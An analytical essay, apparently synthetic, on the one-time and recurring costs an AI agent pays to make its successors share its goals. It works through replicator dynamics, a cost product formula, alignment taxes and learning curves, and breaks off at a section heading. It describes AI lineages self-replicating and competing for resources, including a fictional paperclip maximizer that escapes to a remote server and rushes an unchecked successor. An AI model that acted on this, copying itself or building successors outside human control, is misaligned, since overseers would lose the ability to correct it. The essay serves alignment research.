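# One-time and recurring costs of preserving goals across generations of agents

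## Background: why keeping one's goals could be a competitive handicap

Goal preservation is the work an agent does to ensure that its successors share its final goals, meaning the things it wants for their own sake. A successor is any agent that another agent builds, trains or turns itself into, and that takes over its resources and work. People have always had successors of a kind in their children, their heirs and the staff of institutions they found, but they have had little say over what those successors want. The subject has drawn attention because AI systems may come to design their own replacements, many times over, with much more control over the result. Such an agent has to decide how much of its resources to devote to making sure that its replacement shares its goals. If its rivals devote nothing to this, the effort may put it at a disadvantage.

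A generation is a step from an agent to a successor of a new design, so making an exact copy does not count. A lineage is an agent and all its successors. Value drift is a change in a lineage's goals that its earlier members did not intend.

Suppose two lineages of agents start with equal resources and equal skill at design. The careful lineage wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible, the stock example of an arbitrary goal in this literature, and each member checks that its successor shares this goal before handing over. The indifferent lineage wants its successors to have power and does not care what they do with it. If both find a better design on the same day, the indifferent agent switches it on and starts looking for the next one while the careful agent is still running tests.

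*Alignment Might Never Be Solved, By Humans or AI*, a short and partly fictional essay, describes a paperclip maximizer that has copied itself to a remote server and needs a redesigned successor to exploit faster hardware. The best check it can devise is to run the successor in simulated environments while examining its internal computations, which takes two days. Then it discovers a rival system with 1,193 copies at large, several of which are trying new designs with little concern for what the resulting systems will want. Many of these designs fail, and even more have goals that barely resemble those of the originals, but some succeed. The paperclip maximizer calculates that it will fall irreversibly behind unless it releases its own successor within two hours, so it settles for a shortened check.

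The figures are invented, and the essay offers the story only as an illustration; it describes a slower contest among a large population of AI systems as more realistic. But the story illustrates how a careful agent under pressure is handicapped even if it hurries, which a simple comparison of budgets would miss. The agent can finish the check and fall behind, or cut the check short and accept a greater chance of drift.

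### Selection among lineages

How much such a handicap matters in the long run depends on how shares of influence change over time. *Should we expect the future to be good?* borrows a standard tool for this from evolutionary game theory, the replicator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is group i's share of the population, fᵢ is its propagation rate, and f̄ is the average rate across all groups, weighted by their shares. A group's share grows when it propagates faster than the average and shrinks when it propagates more slowly. If a group starts with 1% of the population and propagates 50% faster per year than everyone else, its share reaches 10% in about five years and 60% in about ten. With a 10% advantage, reaching 60% takes about fifty years. As long as the advantage lasts, the group's share approaches 100%.

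The groups in that paper are people with different outlooks, but the equation applies equally well to lineages of agents. If preserving goals slows a lineage's growth and nothing makes up for it, that lineage loses share to lineages that don't preserve theirs. A lasting difference in growth is enough to select against stable goals, even without war or malice.

The indifferent lineage's goals keep changing, so selection cannot favor any particular one. The indifference itself can spread, but only if successors tend to inherit it, which an indifferent agent does nothing to ensure. Some successors will presumably come to care about a goal by accident and begin to protect it. They then bear the same expense as the careful lineage, and if the expense is heavy, they lose ground to their relatives who stayed indifferent.

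### The case that competition favors no final goal

There is a strong argument that an agent with foresight need not worry about any of this. In *Why might the future be good?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013) used it against the common view that competition will strip away altruism. Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. Rather than let its rival expand unchecked, the altruist will first gather resources just as its rival does, or join with others to stop the rival, and spend what it has gathered on happy people later. On this view, natural selection favors patience and is otherwise neutral. Just as investors who can wait earn higher returns and end up with much of the wealth, the agents with the most influence in a thousand years will be those who cared today about what happens then.

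History does not look much like this, and Christiano offered two explanations. Animals rarely plan backward from a distant aim, so evolution gave them immediate drives to multiply and acquire. Humans plan better, but they can extend their influence through reproduction only by making what he called "very lossy copies". A founder who wants a charitable foundation to outlast him faces a similar difficulty, because the foundation's working values drift back toward those of the people it can hire. Christiano expected machine intelligence to loosen both constraints. His argument therefore assumes that the present generation creates the next one and designs it according to its own values.

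*Should we expect the future to be good?* disputes the link between patience and influence even where that condition holds. People who care about the distant future have more reason to hesitate before drastic steps, because they give more weight to large harms and are more aware that they may be wrong about the consequences or about their own values. Meanwhile, someone with only short-term aims may reshape institutions to suit himself, with effects that last for generations. This handicap comes from caution about acting, so an agent could have it even if all its successors kept its goals perfectly.

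Christiano later generalized the underlying claim and named it the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one with goals its makers did not intend) could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to use it for, which is useful to people who do not yet know what they want. More broadly, the assumption is that agents with one set of goals can gain lasting influence as well as agents with any other by copying their strategies.

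Suppose the assumption is true, and unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources while humans control 99%. The humans can divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and each pursuing influence as effectively. By symmetry, each group should expect to end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans together keep 99%. The argument is weaker for a small minority facing a large majority, because one good strategy is to work mainly with those who share one's values, and the minority cannot copy this from the majority.

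In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrated the idea with a utilitarian, who wants as much welfare as possible, competing against a paperclip maximizer. The two can behave identically until the competition ends, when the utilitarian turns its resources into welfare and the maximizer turns its resources into paperclips. "Stealing" here requires only that an equally good strategy is open to both from the start. The utilitarian doesn't have to watch its rival and follow one move behind, which could be fatal in a fight.

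Christiano thought the assumption was a good enough approximation to reason from, though not strictly true, and he listed eleven ways it could fail. The first was the difficulty of alignment. If every capable AI that anyone could build wanted paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for people who want paperclips and useless for everyone else.

He next listed value drift over human generations, which he considered the most important way strategy-stealing has failed in the past. A sixteenth-century noble with precise wishes for the distant future could do little to bring them about. A noble who believed that later generations would be wiser, and should get what they wanted, only had to wait and make sure civilization did nothing rash. Like the indifferent lineage, this second noble doesn't need to use resources to control what his heirs want, though he cares a great deal whether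 they are wise.

Christiano was not much troubled by this kind of drift, mainly for a moral reason. His own values came from a long series of generations that each gave way to the next, and he was inclined to do the same for those who came after him. He also thought there was a good chance that machines would make most decisions within sixty years, after which the handover between generations would be optional. Competing machines would have only a limited choice, though, because an agent that refuses to build a better successor keeps its goals but falls behind the agents that build one.

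### The objection that imitation has a price

The argument from patience treats the step from an agent to its successor as though it cost nothing. An objection to it starts from there, and the whole exchange has three steps:

1. Values affect success. An agent that enjoys hard work will tend to acquire more than an agent devoted to pleasure, so competition should favor some values over others.
2. Agents can imitate the winners. A pleasure-seeker with enough foresight and self-control sees that indulgence now will leave it weaker later. It works as hard as its rival and spends the proceeds on pleasure afterwards, and competition no longer tells the two apart.
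3. Imitation assumes that goals pass to successors free of charge. The plan succeeds only if the agent that spends the proceeds still wants what the agent that earned them wanted. Ensuring this may be costly, and it is cheaper for some agents than for others, because an agent that is content with any powerful successor has much less to verify.

It is hard to dispute that values affected success in the past. Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, traces human values to specific evolutionary mechanisms, above all Malthusian competition, in which populations grow until they press against the limits of their resources. The dispute is about whether foresight can make agents' future success independent of what they want. A lineage of agents that checks whether its successors share its goals can copy everything an indifferent rival does except skipping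 those checks. If it skips them too, it risks losing the goals it meant to preserve.

Preserving one's goals can be a handicap in activities other than designing new minds. Some people give to charity while young because they fear they will later lose the desire to give, and some devout people avoid learning things that might unsettle their faith. Each group gives up something, money or knowledge, to protect what it values. States faced a similar choice when founding colonies, many of which eventually broke with them. A country that sent out no settlers until it was sure of their loyalty would have had few colonies. Some of the disloyal colonies also became very influential and carried much of the parent country's culture with them.

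Comparisons between whole societies are less persuasive. Authoritarian governments spend heavily on controlling what their subjects say and believe, and the most powerful societies today are not those that try hardest to make themselves permanent. One would expect this if enforcing stability made a society less competitive. But authoritarian societies differ from their rivals in many other ways, and their rulers are usually protecting their own position at least as much as any set of goals.

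Neither the orthogonality thesis nor coherence theorems answer the objection. The orthogonality thesis holds that a mind of any level of ability can in principle have any final goal. This implies that a highly capable careful agent is possible, but not that it can produce faithful successors with as few resources as an indifferent agent needs to produce unfaithful ones. Coherence theorems are mathematical results often taken to show that an agent must act as if it maximizes some consistent measure of value or else waste resources. They don't show that an agent that lets its goals drift is wasteful and will be removed by competition, because an indifferent agent can be perfectly consistent. It values a future in which its successors are numerous and powerful, whatever they want, so drift is not a loss by that measure.

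Carlsmith made the same point in passing while listing several ways strategy-stealing might fail. He imagined an agent that says of its children, "I don't care what they value", and noted that it would save the resources that others use to prevent drift. He did not estimate the size of this saving, and he was more worried by what he called locusts, value systems devoted only to growing and consuming as fast as possible.

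His talk also distinguishes two reasons a lineage may be at a disadvantage. It may be technically hard to point an AI at the lineage's goal, or the content of the goal may be a handicap, as when an honest agent refuses to lie and a dishonest competitor does not. The saving from indifference to drift involves both. An agent gets the saving because of what it wants, but the size of the saving depends on how hard it is to transmit goals. If agents could give any goal to any successor without effort, indifference would save nothing, and the two lineages would compete as equals in this respect.

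### Autopoietic agents

In this objection, agents that do well under continuing competition are called autopoietic, from the Greek for "self-making". An agent is autopoietic if its actions increase, in expectation, the number and influence of agents similar to itself, whatever its motive. An agent that wants only powerful successors may be autopoietic, and so may an effective paperclip maximizer that builds more paperclip maximizers to get more paperclips. An agent that follows fixed rules of conduct is also autopoietic if following them happens to extend its influence.

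Autopoietic agents tend to gain influence by definition, which proves nothing by itself. The substantive claim is about how similar their successors have to be. Agents that accept a looser resemblance can adopt new designs sooner and spread more freely, but a stricter standard produces descendants more like the original agent, which also counts toward being autopoietic. The most competitive degree of resemblance is somewhere between these extremes and probably varies with circumstances.

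The careful and the indifferent lineage are therefore best understood as two ends of a scale. Careful agents are in trouble if the most competitive degree of fidelity is lower than their goal requires, even if competition doesn't favor complete indifference. An agent that wants one exact thing from the distant future requires a high degree of fidelity.

### Christiano's concession

Christiano accepted the logic of this objection but doubted its premise. A critic feared that unchecked evolution among future agents would eliminate everything people care about. Christiano replied that evolution selects for agents that are patient and want resources, but leaves preferences about distant generations mostly unchanged. He allowed that evolution might select for particular values if agents cannot delegate reliably, or if it is "very expensive to build systems with stable values". He said he would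 bet against this, and added that understanding the phenomenon is precisely the alignment problem.

The concession narrows the disagreement considerably. Both sides accept that patient agents can imitate one another's ways of gathering resources, and that costly goal preservation would undermine this imitation. The remaining question is about the cost. Calling it "very expensive" does not settle the question, because a very large cost can still come only once. A lineage that devotes many resources to developing methods of goal preservation, then uses those methods for all its successors, suffers a limited setback. A much smaller cost could do more harm if it recurred with every new design.

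In the replicator equation, the difference between a one-time and a recurring cost is how long lineages that preserve their goals grow more slowly than those that don't. Some participants in this debate expect the gap in growth rates to close once agents understand how to pass on their goals, while others expect it to reopen with each new kind of mind. Competition might also end before the gap does much damage, in which case a lineage that preserves its goals would only need to survive until then.

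## How one-time and repeated costs add up over generations

An agent that wants its successor to share its goals can be held back in at least five ways. It has to develop verification methods, meaning any tests, inspections or proofs that show what goals a successor has. It has to apply these methods to each successor, and it has to wait for the results while its rivals keep growing. It may have to turn down a powerful design because it cannot tell what goals an agent built that way would have. It may also make fewer copies of itself because some might later pursue other goals.

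Agents can reuse a method once it exists, so developing methods is the cost most likely to be one-time. Checking, waiting, rejecting designs and limiting copies are recurring costs unless something reduces them.

### Three alignment taxes

AI developers already face a version of this problem when they try to make a model pursue the goals they intend. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, described three "alignment taxes" in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, such as researchers' time, computing power and payments to people who rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to align a newly trained model well enough to release it.

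Leike's development tax covers both inventing a method and applying it to a particular model, and these add up very differently over many generations. A lineage that rejects a design it cannot check incurs a performance tax, because the successor it builds instead is weaker. Limiting the number of copies has no exact counterpart on Leike's list, because each agent is as capable as a rival's agents but fewer of them are at work.

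Leike's figures come from InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. His rough guess was that this work cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. The alignment process took about nine months for GPT-3, and reusing data and code later cut it to three. Leike warned against treating this as a cost that a developer can amortize, or spread over so many generations that the cost per generation approaches zero. At some point more capable models will need different techniques, and a faster version of the old procedure will not help with those.

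A performance tax is harder to quantify. Leike suggested measuring the extra computing power an aligned model needs to match an unaligned one. If the aligned model always has to produce two answers and pick the better one, the tax is 100%. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (2026) found no mathematical definition of the tax in earlier work and cites evidence that the loss varies by task. For a lineage in competition, a loss of skill at tasks that drive growth, such as designing successors, matters more than a loss of skill at poetry because it would slow the lineage down.

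Agents might also save money by using expensive safeguards selectively. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes reserving expensive, very safe AI agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If such an agent costs ten times as much as an ordinary one and handles 1% of the work, total costs rise by 9%. This reduces the recurring cost but does not eliminate it. Building a successor is also presumably among the tasks an agent would least want to leave unchecked.

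### The product formula

Suppose two lineages start with equal resources and would grow equally fast if neither spent anything on goal preservation. At generation k, the careful lineage gives up a fraction cₖ of its resources to preserve its goals, counting lost time and lost ability as well as money. After n generations, its size relative to its rival is

Rₙ = (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) … (1 − cₙ)

This model is only an illustration, and the percentages that follow are invented. It leaves out war, trade, theft of ideas and, for now, any benefit of having faithful successors.

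If no single cost takes everything, the ratio stays above some positive number forever when the sum c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + … is finite, and falls to zero when the sum is infinite. This is because the logarithm of 1 − c is close to −c when c is small, so the logarithm of the ratio falls by roughly the total of all the costs so far. A finite total therefore limits how far the logarithm can fall.

The table applies the formula to four patterns of cost. If the two lineages together own everything, a ratio of R corresponds to a share of R/(1 + R).

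| Cost of goal preservation | Ratio after 100 generations | Ratio after 1,000 generations | Share after 1,000 generations | Ratio in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% once, then nothing | 0.90 | 0.90 | 47% | 0.90 |
| 1% at every generation | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 0.004% | 0 |
| 10% at first, halving each generation | 0.81 | 0.81 | 45% | 0.81 |
| 10% divided by the number of the generation | 0.59 | 0.47 | 32% | 0 |

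If the cost in generation k is 10% divided by k, it is 10% in the first generation, 5% in the second, 3.3% in the third, and so on. The cost shrinks toward zero, but the lineage still eventually loses almost all of its share, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The decline is extremely slow. After a million generations the ratio is still about 0.24, a share of 19%, and each further halving of the ratio takes about a thousand times as many generations as have already passed. The lineage would have to compete for a very long time before this pattern could be distinguished from a harmless one.

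A 1% cost in every generation is much worse, and after 69 generations it has done as much damage as losing half of all resources once. A large head start only delays the result. A careful lineage that starts with 99% of all resources and bears a 1% cost each generation is down to half after about 460 generations, and down to 1% after about 460 more. Over a short contest, though, a small recurring cost does little harm. After ten generations at 1%, the ratio is 0.90, the same as after a one-time cost of 10%.

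The formula also applies to the risk of value drift, which an agent accepts when it shortens its checks. If each generation has a 1% chance of losing the lineage's goals, the goals have a 37% chance of surviving 100 generations, and that chance approaches zero in the long run. A lineage can keep both its goals and its share only if its costs and its risks each add up to a finite total over all generations.

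*Safety tax functions*, an essay on dangerous technologies in general, distinguishes "once-and-done" problems from "ongoing" ones. Noisy signals were a once-and-done problem, because error-correcting codes solved it and applying them takes little effort. Computer security is ongoing, because each advance in the underlying systems opens new lines of attack. According to the essay, many problems have features of both, with a one-time cost to find the main solution and a smaller recurring cost that never ends. It therefore treats the required spending on safety as a function of how capable the technology is, and this spending typically peaks and then settles at a lower level.

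In a long competition between lineages, the cost's final level matters more than its peak. If the cost peaks at 30% and then falls to zero, the lineage stays at 70% of its rival's size. If it instead settles at 0.1%, the lineage loses another 63% of its remaining relative size over the next thousand generations and continues to shrink.

### When a recurring bill becomes a shrinking fraction

The formula counts costs as a fraction of the lineage's resources, so the sum can be finite even if agents verify their successors at every generation. Suppose checking a successor always costs the same amount and the lineage's resources double each generation. If the cost is 10% of resources at first, it is 5% at the next generation and 2.5% at the one after. The third row of the table shows this case, in which the ratio settles at 0.81. More generally, the sum is finite whenever the absolute cost grows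 by a constant factor each generation and the lineage's resources grow by a larger one.

Some evidence suggests that the cost of preserving goals grows slowly. Leike judged that most of InstructGPT's alignment cost did not depend on the model's size, and that a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken a similar amount of effort. He added that developers probably spend more on aligning larger models because more is at stake. A more capable successor may also have more abilities to test and more ways to hide its goals. If the cost of checking it rises in proportion to everything else the lineage does, checking will take up the same share of the lineage's effort as it grows.

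In a related example from Leike, AI systems do the alignment research for each new generation of AI. If this research would normally take 1% of the cost of developing the new system, and safety measures make the AI researchers eleven times as expensive to run, the research would still take only 11% of the development cost, which a developer could afford. But Leike noted that this works only if the performance tax doesn't rise much from one generation to the next, because otherwise the taxes compound.

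Even without such a rise, an 11% expense adds up to a large loss if it applies to all of a lineage's resources in every generation. After ten generations the ratio is 0.31. If the lineage uses only a tenth of its resources to develop successors, the expense is 1.1% of the total and the ratio after ten generations is 0.90. The damage a given expense does therefore depends on how much of the lineage's activity goes into building successors.

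The alternative in Leike's essay is an alignment method that works for all later systems, however capable. Then the only question is whether people can raise enough money to find it in time, and research that is ten or even a hundred times as expensive might be acceptable. This expense appears once in the product formula.

### Learning by doing

Even if the work recurs, practice may make it cheaper. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the labor needed to build an aircraft fell by a constant fraction each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law generalizes this to other products:

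cost of a unit ∝ x^(−α)

Here x is cumulative production, used as a measure of experience, and α determines how fast costs fall. The learning rate is the percentage by which costs fall each time experience doubles, so a larger α means a higher learning rate. For solar panels, the standard example, Our World in Data's *Learning curves* puts the learning rate at about 20%. At that rate, four decades of growth reduced the price from $106 to $0.38 per watt.

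Suppose goal preservation follows Wright's law, and each generation adds one unit of experience. The total cost is then finite only if α is greater than 1, which means that costs must more than halve with each doubling of experience. If they exactly halve, the cost of generation k is proportional to 1/k, as in the last row of the table.

Few technologies improve this fast. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, give a typical learning rate of 20%, or an α of about 0.32. If a lineage starts with a cost of 10% and learns at this rate, its cost falls to 2.3% by the hundredth generation. But its ratio is only about 0.04 by then and about one ten-millionth after 1,000 generations, so the lineage practically disappears even though its cost of preserving its goals keeps falling.

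Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated α for 51 products. It was 0.07 for wind turbines, 0.38 for solar panels and 0.85 for transistors, which correspond to learning rates of about 5%, 23% and 44%. Only seven products had an α above 1, among them milk, neoprene rubber and sodium. Production of all seven grew slowly, and the researchers explain that their correction for output before the records began inflates α in such cases. The sample also favors successful technologies, because the data come from published experience curves and the researchers kept only products with significant improvement. According to Our World in Data, most technologies, such as bicycles and refrigerators, do not follow Wright's law. Nuclear reactors have become more expensive with experience in some places.

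McNerney and colleagues also offer a theory of why some technologies learn faster than others. They model a technology as a set of components, each of which affects the cost of d components, counting itself. An innovator picks a component, tries new versions of everything it affects, and keeps the change only if the total cost of that group falls. The more components depend on one another, the less likely a random change is to help. When every component affects the same number of others, they find that

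α = 1/(γd)

where γ measures how hard it is to find cheaper versions of a single component. When γ is 1, a new version is equally likely to have any cost within the possible range. With γ = 1 and d = 3, the learning rate is about 20%.

Since a component always affects itself, d is at least 1. An α above 1 therefore requires both a γ below 1, which means that very cheap versions are unusually easy to find, and nearly independent components. Nobody knows whether verification of goals has these properties, but it seems unlikely, because a test of what an agent wants usually has to account for how the agent reasons and what it knows about the test.

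Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, reaches a more hopeful result for some environments. In his model, a learner meets one situation after another, and its level of learning is the probability that it has already mastered the next one. If there is a fixed number of situations and all are equally common, the part still to be learned shrinks exponentially. Applied to goal preservation, the model implies that the costs add up to a finite sum. If there are 20 kinds of verification problem, and each uses 10% of resources the first time it comes up and nothing afterwards, the ratio can't fall below 0.9^20, or about 0.12.

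If rare situations keep appearing, with frequencies that follow a power law, the model gives a power-law curve with an exponent of a/(a + 1), where a describes the distribution of situations. This exponent is always below 1, so the corresponding costs have an infinite sum. Forgetting has the same effect, because a learner that sometimes loses what it has mastered never gets its error down to zero. Similarly, a lineage whose successors could not use some of their predecessors' methods would face a permanent cost. Novikov acknowledges that his model leaves out generalization, the ability to use what one has learned in new situations. This omission is serious here because an agent with a good general theory of minds might handle a new situation without having to learn it from scratch.

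#### More than one unit of experience per generation

The requirement that costs more than halve assumes that each generation counts as one unit of production. But Wright's law relates cost to cumulative production, and a growing lineage may produce far more in each generation than in the one before. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues studied 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013) and found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. When production grows this way, Wright's law implies that costs fall exponentially with time, whatever the learning rate.

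Suppose a lineage's experience with verification doubles every generation and its learning rate is the ordinary 20%. A cost of 10% falls to 8%, then to 6.4%, and the ratio settles at about 0.60. If the lineage instead gained one unit of experience per generation, the ratio would keep falling toward zero at the same learning rate. The result depends heavily on what counts as experience. Experience can grow as fast as the population if the lineage learns something useful for later successors from every test of every copy. But if it learns only from new kinds of minds, it may learn little more from a billion tests of one design than from a thousand.

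An agent might also be able to lower its costs by practising deliberately. During the Second World War, demand for weapons rose because of the war, not because they had become cheaper. Prices still fell as output grew, and fell more slowly when demand dropped after the war. Our World in Data takes this as evidence that experience itself lowers costs. A careful agent could therefore practise on designs it never intends to release, though the practice would use resources.

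Learning may not transfer, though. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) examines this problem for machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The two main types on the market have different materials, manufacturing processes and supply chains. A forecaster who assumes shared learning expects sales of either type to make both cheaper, while one who assumes fragmented learning expects each type's cost to fall only with its own sales. The paper finds that both assumptions are defensible and lead to very different forecasts.

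If learning about minds is fragmented, a lineage returns to the start of the learning curve whenever it adopts a sufficiently new design. Suppose a cost starts at 10% and halves each generation, but returns to 10% every ten generations. Each cycle multiplies the ratio by 0.81, so after 100 generations it is 0.13. The cost therefore recurs, even though the lineage learns quickly within each cycle.

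### Delay

Unlike money spent on verification, time spent on it reduces a lineage's resources by an amount that depends on how fast the lineages are growing. If both lineages double their resources every year and the careful one loses a month once, it will from then on have 2^(−1/12), or about 0.94, of its rival's resources, which is 49% of their combined total. The same delay would leave it 50% behind its rival if resources doubled every month, and about 0.6% behind if they doubled every ten years.

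Repeated delays accumulate. Suppose that resources double with each generation, and that a generation takes the indifferent lineage 12 months and the careful lineage 13, because checking adds a month. After 13 years the indifferent lineage has completed 13 generations and the careful one 12, so the careful lineage has half as many resources. After 130 years it is ten generations behind, and the indifferent lineage has about 1,000 times as many resources.

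These figures assume that growth stops during the check, which is too pessimistic for most situations. The old agent can usually keep working while it tests its replacement. If the old design doubles its resources every twelve months and the new one would do so every ten, waiting a month reduces resources by only about 1%. The lineage might also start designing the next successor before it has finished testing the current one. If it can overlap the work completely, it remains one month behind and the ratio stays near 0.94. But the delays add up if only the finished successor is capable enough to design the next one.

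The kind of contest the lineages are in therefore matters. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) distinguishes how well an AI system performs, how much it costs and how soon it can exist, which correspond roughly to Leike's three taxes. In one of his scenarios, the first system to reach a certain level of ability improves so rapidly that its owner gains control over the future. A project that finishes 100 days later then loses, even if its system would be twice as capable and half as expensive. If there were no such threshold and resources doubled every year, a 100-day delay would leave the project with 83% of its rival's resources, other things being equal.

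In another scenario, AI agents gradually take over the economy over several decades, and nobody has most of the power. Kokotajlo considers dates mostly irrelevant here, while small differences in cost and performance have time to outweigh luck. Gradual competition is therefore safer for a lineage with a one-time cost and more dangerous for one with recurring costs.

A threshold can reverse this ranking. If the decisive moment comes after ten generations, a lineage that spent 30% on research at the beginning arrives with a ratio of 0.70, while one that spends 1% on each check arrives with 0.90. The research might eventually have saved more than it used, but only after the contest was decided. An agent that foresees such a threshold has reason to postpone resource-intensive research, even if it would eventually let all its successors be verified with few resources. The same can happen in races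 for territory if nobody can dislodge the first to arrive.

### Subtracting the benefits of fidelity

Successors whose goals nobody has checked may sabotage their maker, fight one another or refuse to cooperate. The calculation so far has left out these problems for the indifferent lineage. To account for them, the product formula should use the net cost, which is what a lineage spends on goal preservation minus the losses this spending prevents. If the net cost is negative, the careful lineage grows faster than its rival.

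Betrayal reduces the lineage's size only by as much as the conflict destroys. If a successor seizes its maker's equipment and uses it just as productively, the maker has lost but the lineage has not. Suppose unchecked successors start a fight in 5% of generations, and each fight destroys 20% of the lineage's resources. The average loss is then 1% per generation, so preventing these fights would roughly offset a check that uses 1% of resources each generation. An indifferent agent could also check only for signs of violence or sabotage, without trying to learn what its successor ultimately wants. This narrower check would capture most of the benefit and may use far fewer resources.

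*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that alignment can pay for itself in today's AI. Leike gave an example in which people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But the original model was trained only to continue text, not to help anyone. An indifferent agent also wants capable successors, so it would make most of the same improvements. Leike's example shows that training a model to do useful work is worth the money, which is a much weaker claim than that preserving a particular final goal is worth the money.

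In viruses, a very different kind of lineage from agents, copying more accurately can reduce overall fitness. Fitzsimmons, Woods and colleagues (2018), in *A speed–fidelity trade-off determines the mutation rate and virulence*, compared ordinary poliovirus with a mutant that makes fewer errors when it copies its genetic material. Harmful mutations reduced the ordinary virus's fitness by an estimated 0.137 and the mutant's by only 0.037. But when the two competed directly, the mutant's fitness was 0.78 relative to the ordinary virus, mainly because it reproduced more slowly.

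The researchers then selected for speed by repeatedly collecting the viruses early and using them to infect new cells. The accurate mutant reverted to the ordinary form within 15 rounds in all five populations. When they made this reversion difficult by changing more of the genetic code, other mutations appeared that together increased both fitness and the error rate.

The experiments gave little evidence that the ordinary virus's errors help it adapt. It adapted slightly faster than the accurate virus in human cells, but more slowly in mouse cells. Its high mutation rate appears to be a by-product of fast replication. Indifference to preserving goals could similarly spread among agents because it saves effort, even if the resulting drift in goals is useless.

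The comparison with viruses has limits. Most mutations make a virus less able to reproduce, but an agent with altered goals may be as capable as before, so drift might be less of a handicap than mutation. On the other hand, an agent may be able to look ahead and invent a way to copy itself accurately with fewer resources, which a virus cannot do.

### The most competitive degree of stability

The most competitive degree of fidelity depends on both its benefits and its costs. Suppose that spending 1% of resources on checking successors avoids losses of 3%, that a second 1% avoids another 1.5%, and that a third avoids only 0.3%. A lineage then grows fastest by spending 2%. A lineage whose goals are so exact that it needs to spend 3% still does better than one that spends nothing. But it grows 0.7% more slowly per generation than a lineage that spends 2%, and after 100 generations it is about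 half as large.

Preserving a goal therefore handicaps an agent only when the agent puts more resources into it than the most competitive level. An agent may not need to exceed that level if its goal, such as a world with many flourishing minds of any kind, can survive some distortion.

The level of copying accuracy that makes poliovirus most competitive rises when a drug causes extra mutations, because accuracy helps more when errors are common. At one dose of the drug ribavirin, the accurate strain was as fit as the ordinary virus, and *Why are RNA virus mutation rates so damn high?* notes that the accurate strain does better only in the presence of such drugs.

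For agents, the best level of stability may be lower near unclaimed resources or new ideas, though this is speculation. A lineage that reaches an empty region or a new class of designs can grow very quickly, so each month of delay loses it more growth. If the new designs are also unlike anything its methods were made for, it has to wait longer or take a greater risk. Where all resources have owners and little is left to discover, the average lineage cannot grow, so it gains less by hurrying.

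### Does indifference last?

The product formula also assumes the indifferent lineage stays indifferent, but some of its successors may come to care about a goal by accident. Suppose 2% of the indifferent agents' resources pass to such successors each generation, and these successors then spend 1% of their resources per generation to keep their new goals.

The careful lineage outgrows the agents that remain indifferent, because it loses only 1% of its resources per generation to verification while they lose 2% to this conversion. It still loses ground to the converts at first, because they keep receiving resources that grew without any loss to verification. Eventually the indifferent agents hold almost nothing, the converts hold two-thirds of all resources, and the careful lineage holds one-third, even though it keeps losing 1% every generation. If the converts' goals differ widely, the careful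 lineage may even be the largest group with shared goals.

With a conversion rate of 0.1%, the result is close to the simple formula's. After 100 generations, the careful lineage has fallen to 0.40 times the size of the remaining indifferent population, and that ratio keeps falling. The outcome depends on whether indifferent agents start to care faster than carefulness slows the careful lineage's growth.

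An indifferent agent with foresight would probably try to keep the conversion rate low, because it wants its successors to be powerful, and a successor that spends its resources on paperclips or on protecting its love of paperclips will have less power later. The agent would therefore have to do some verification of its own, though perhaps less than the careful lineage does. Successors that waste resources on a goal grow more slowly than those that do not, so competition removes some of the indifferent agent's mistakes. A careful agent gets no such help, since a successor that has lost the original goal may grow as fast as one that has kept it, or faster.

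## Why the cost might be paid only once

An early AI that wants to preserve its goals may know very little about them. Suppose training gives a neural network the goal of making paperclips, and the network now wants to build an improved version of itself for specialized hardware. It may not understand how the numbers inside it produce this goal, just as people don't know which connections in their brains make them love their children. Before it can pass the goal on, it has to work out most of the theory of how minds come to have goals and how to give a new mind a particular goal.

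Preserving its goals through an upgrade could take an agent a great deal of work, but there is a good argument that it would need to do most of that work only once. Afterward, it has a clear statement of what it wants, a theory of goal preservation and a more intelligent successor that can use both. The next upgrade is easier, and the ones after that are almost trivial. New designs may require some new mathematics, but probably not a whole new theory.

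An agent that builds a better successor has several advantages over the people now trying to align AI. It must be at least as good at AI design as the best humans, or it could not build that successor. It can examine its own internal workings directly. And if its goals are only a rough copy of what its makers wanted, they may be simple enough to copy again without much difficulty.

### A few expensive generations

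Selection may have little time to act on agents' goals. An AI that needs more workers can copy itself exactly, so it needs a new design only when it wants a much more capable mind. After a few redesigns, agents might reliably give their successors their own goals, which would then stop drifting. Until then, an agent with a definite goal has strong reasons not to build an indifferent successor, which would do nothing for that goal. Even if designing a successor that shares its goal takes ten times as much computation, the agent will do so unless a rival is very close behind.

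Even if goal preservation uses resources for only a few generations, it can leave a lineage at a lasting disadvantage. Suppose it takes 30% of the lineage's resources in the first generation, 20%, 10% and 5% in the next three, and nothing after that. The lineage ends up with 0.48 times the resources of a rival that makes no effort to preserve its goals. It survives because the drain ends, but its share settles at 32% instead of half.

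The goals that the lineage preserves may not be the original ones. If each of the first five handovers has a 10% chance of distorting the goals, the chance that they survive all five is 59%. If they don't survive, the lineage will preserve the distorted goals once it has perfected its methods.

### Checks that cost almost nothing

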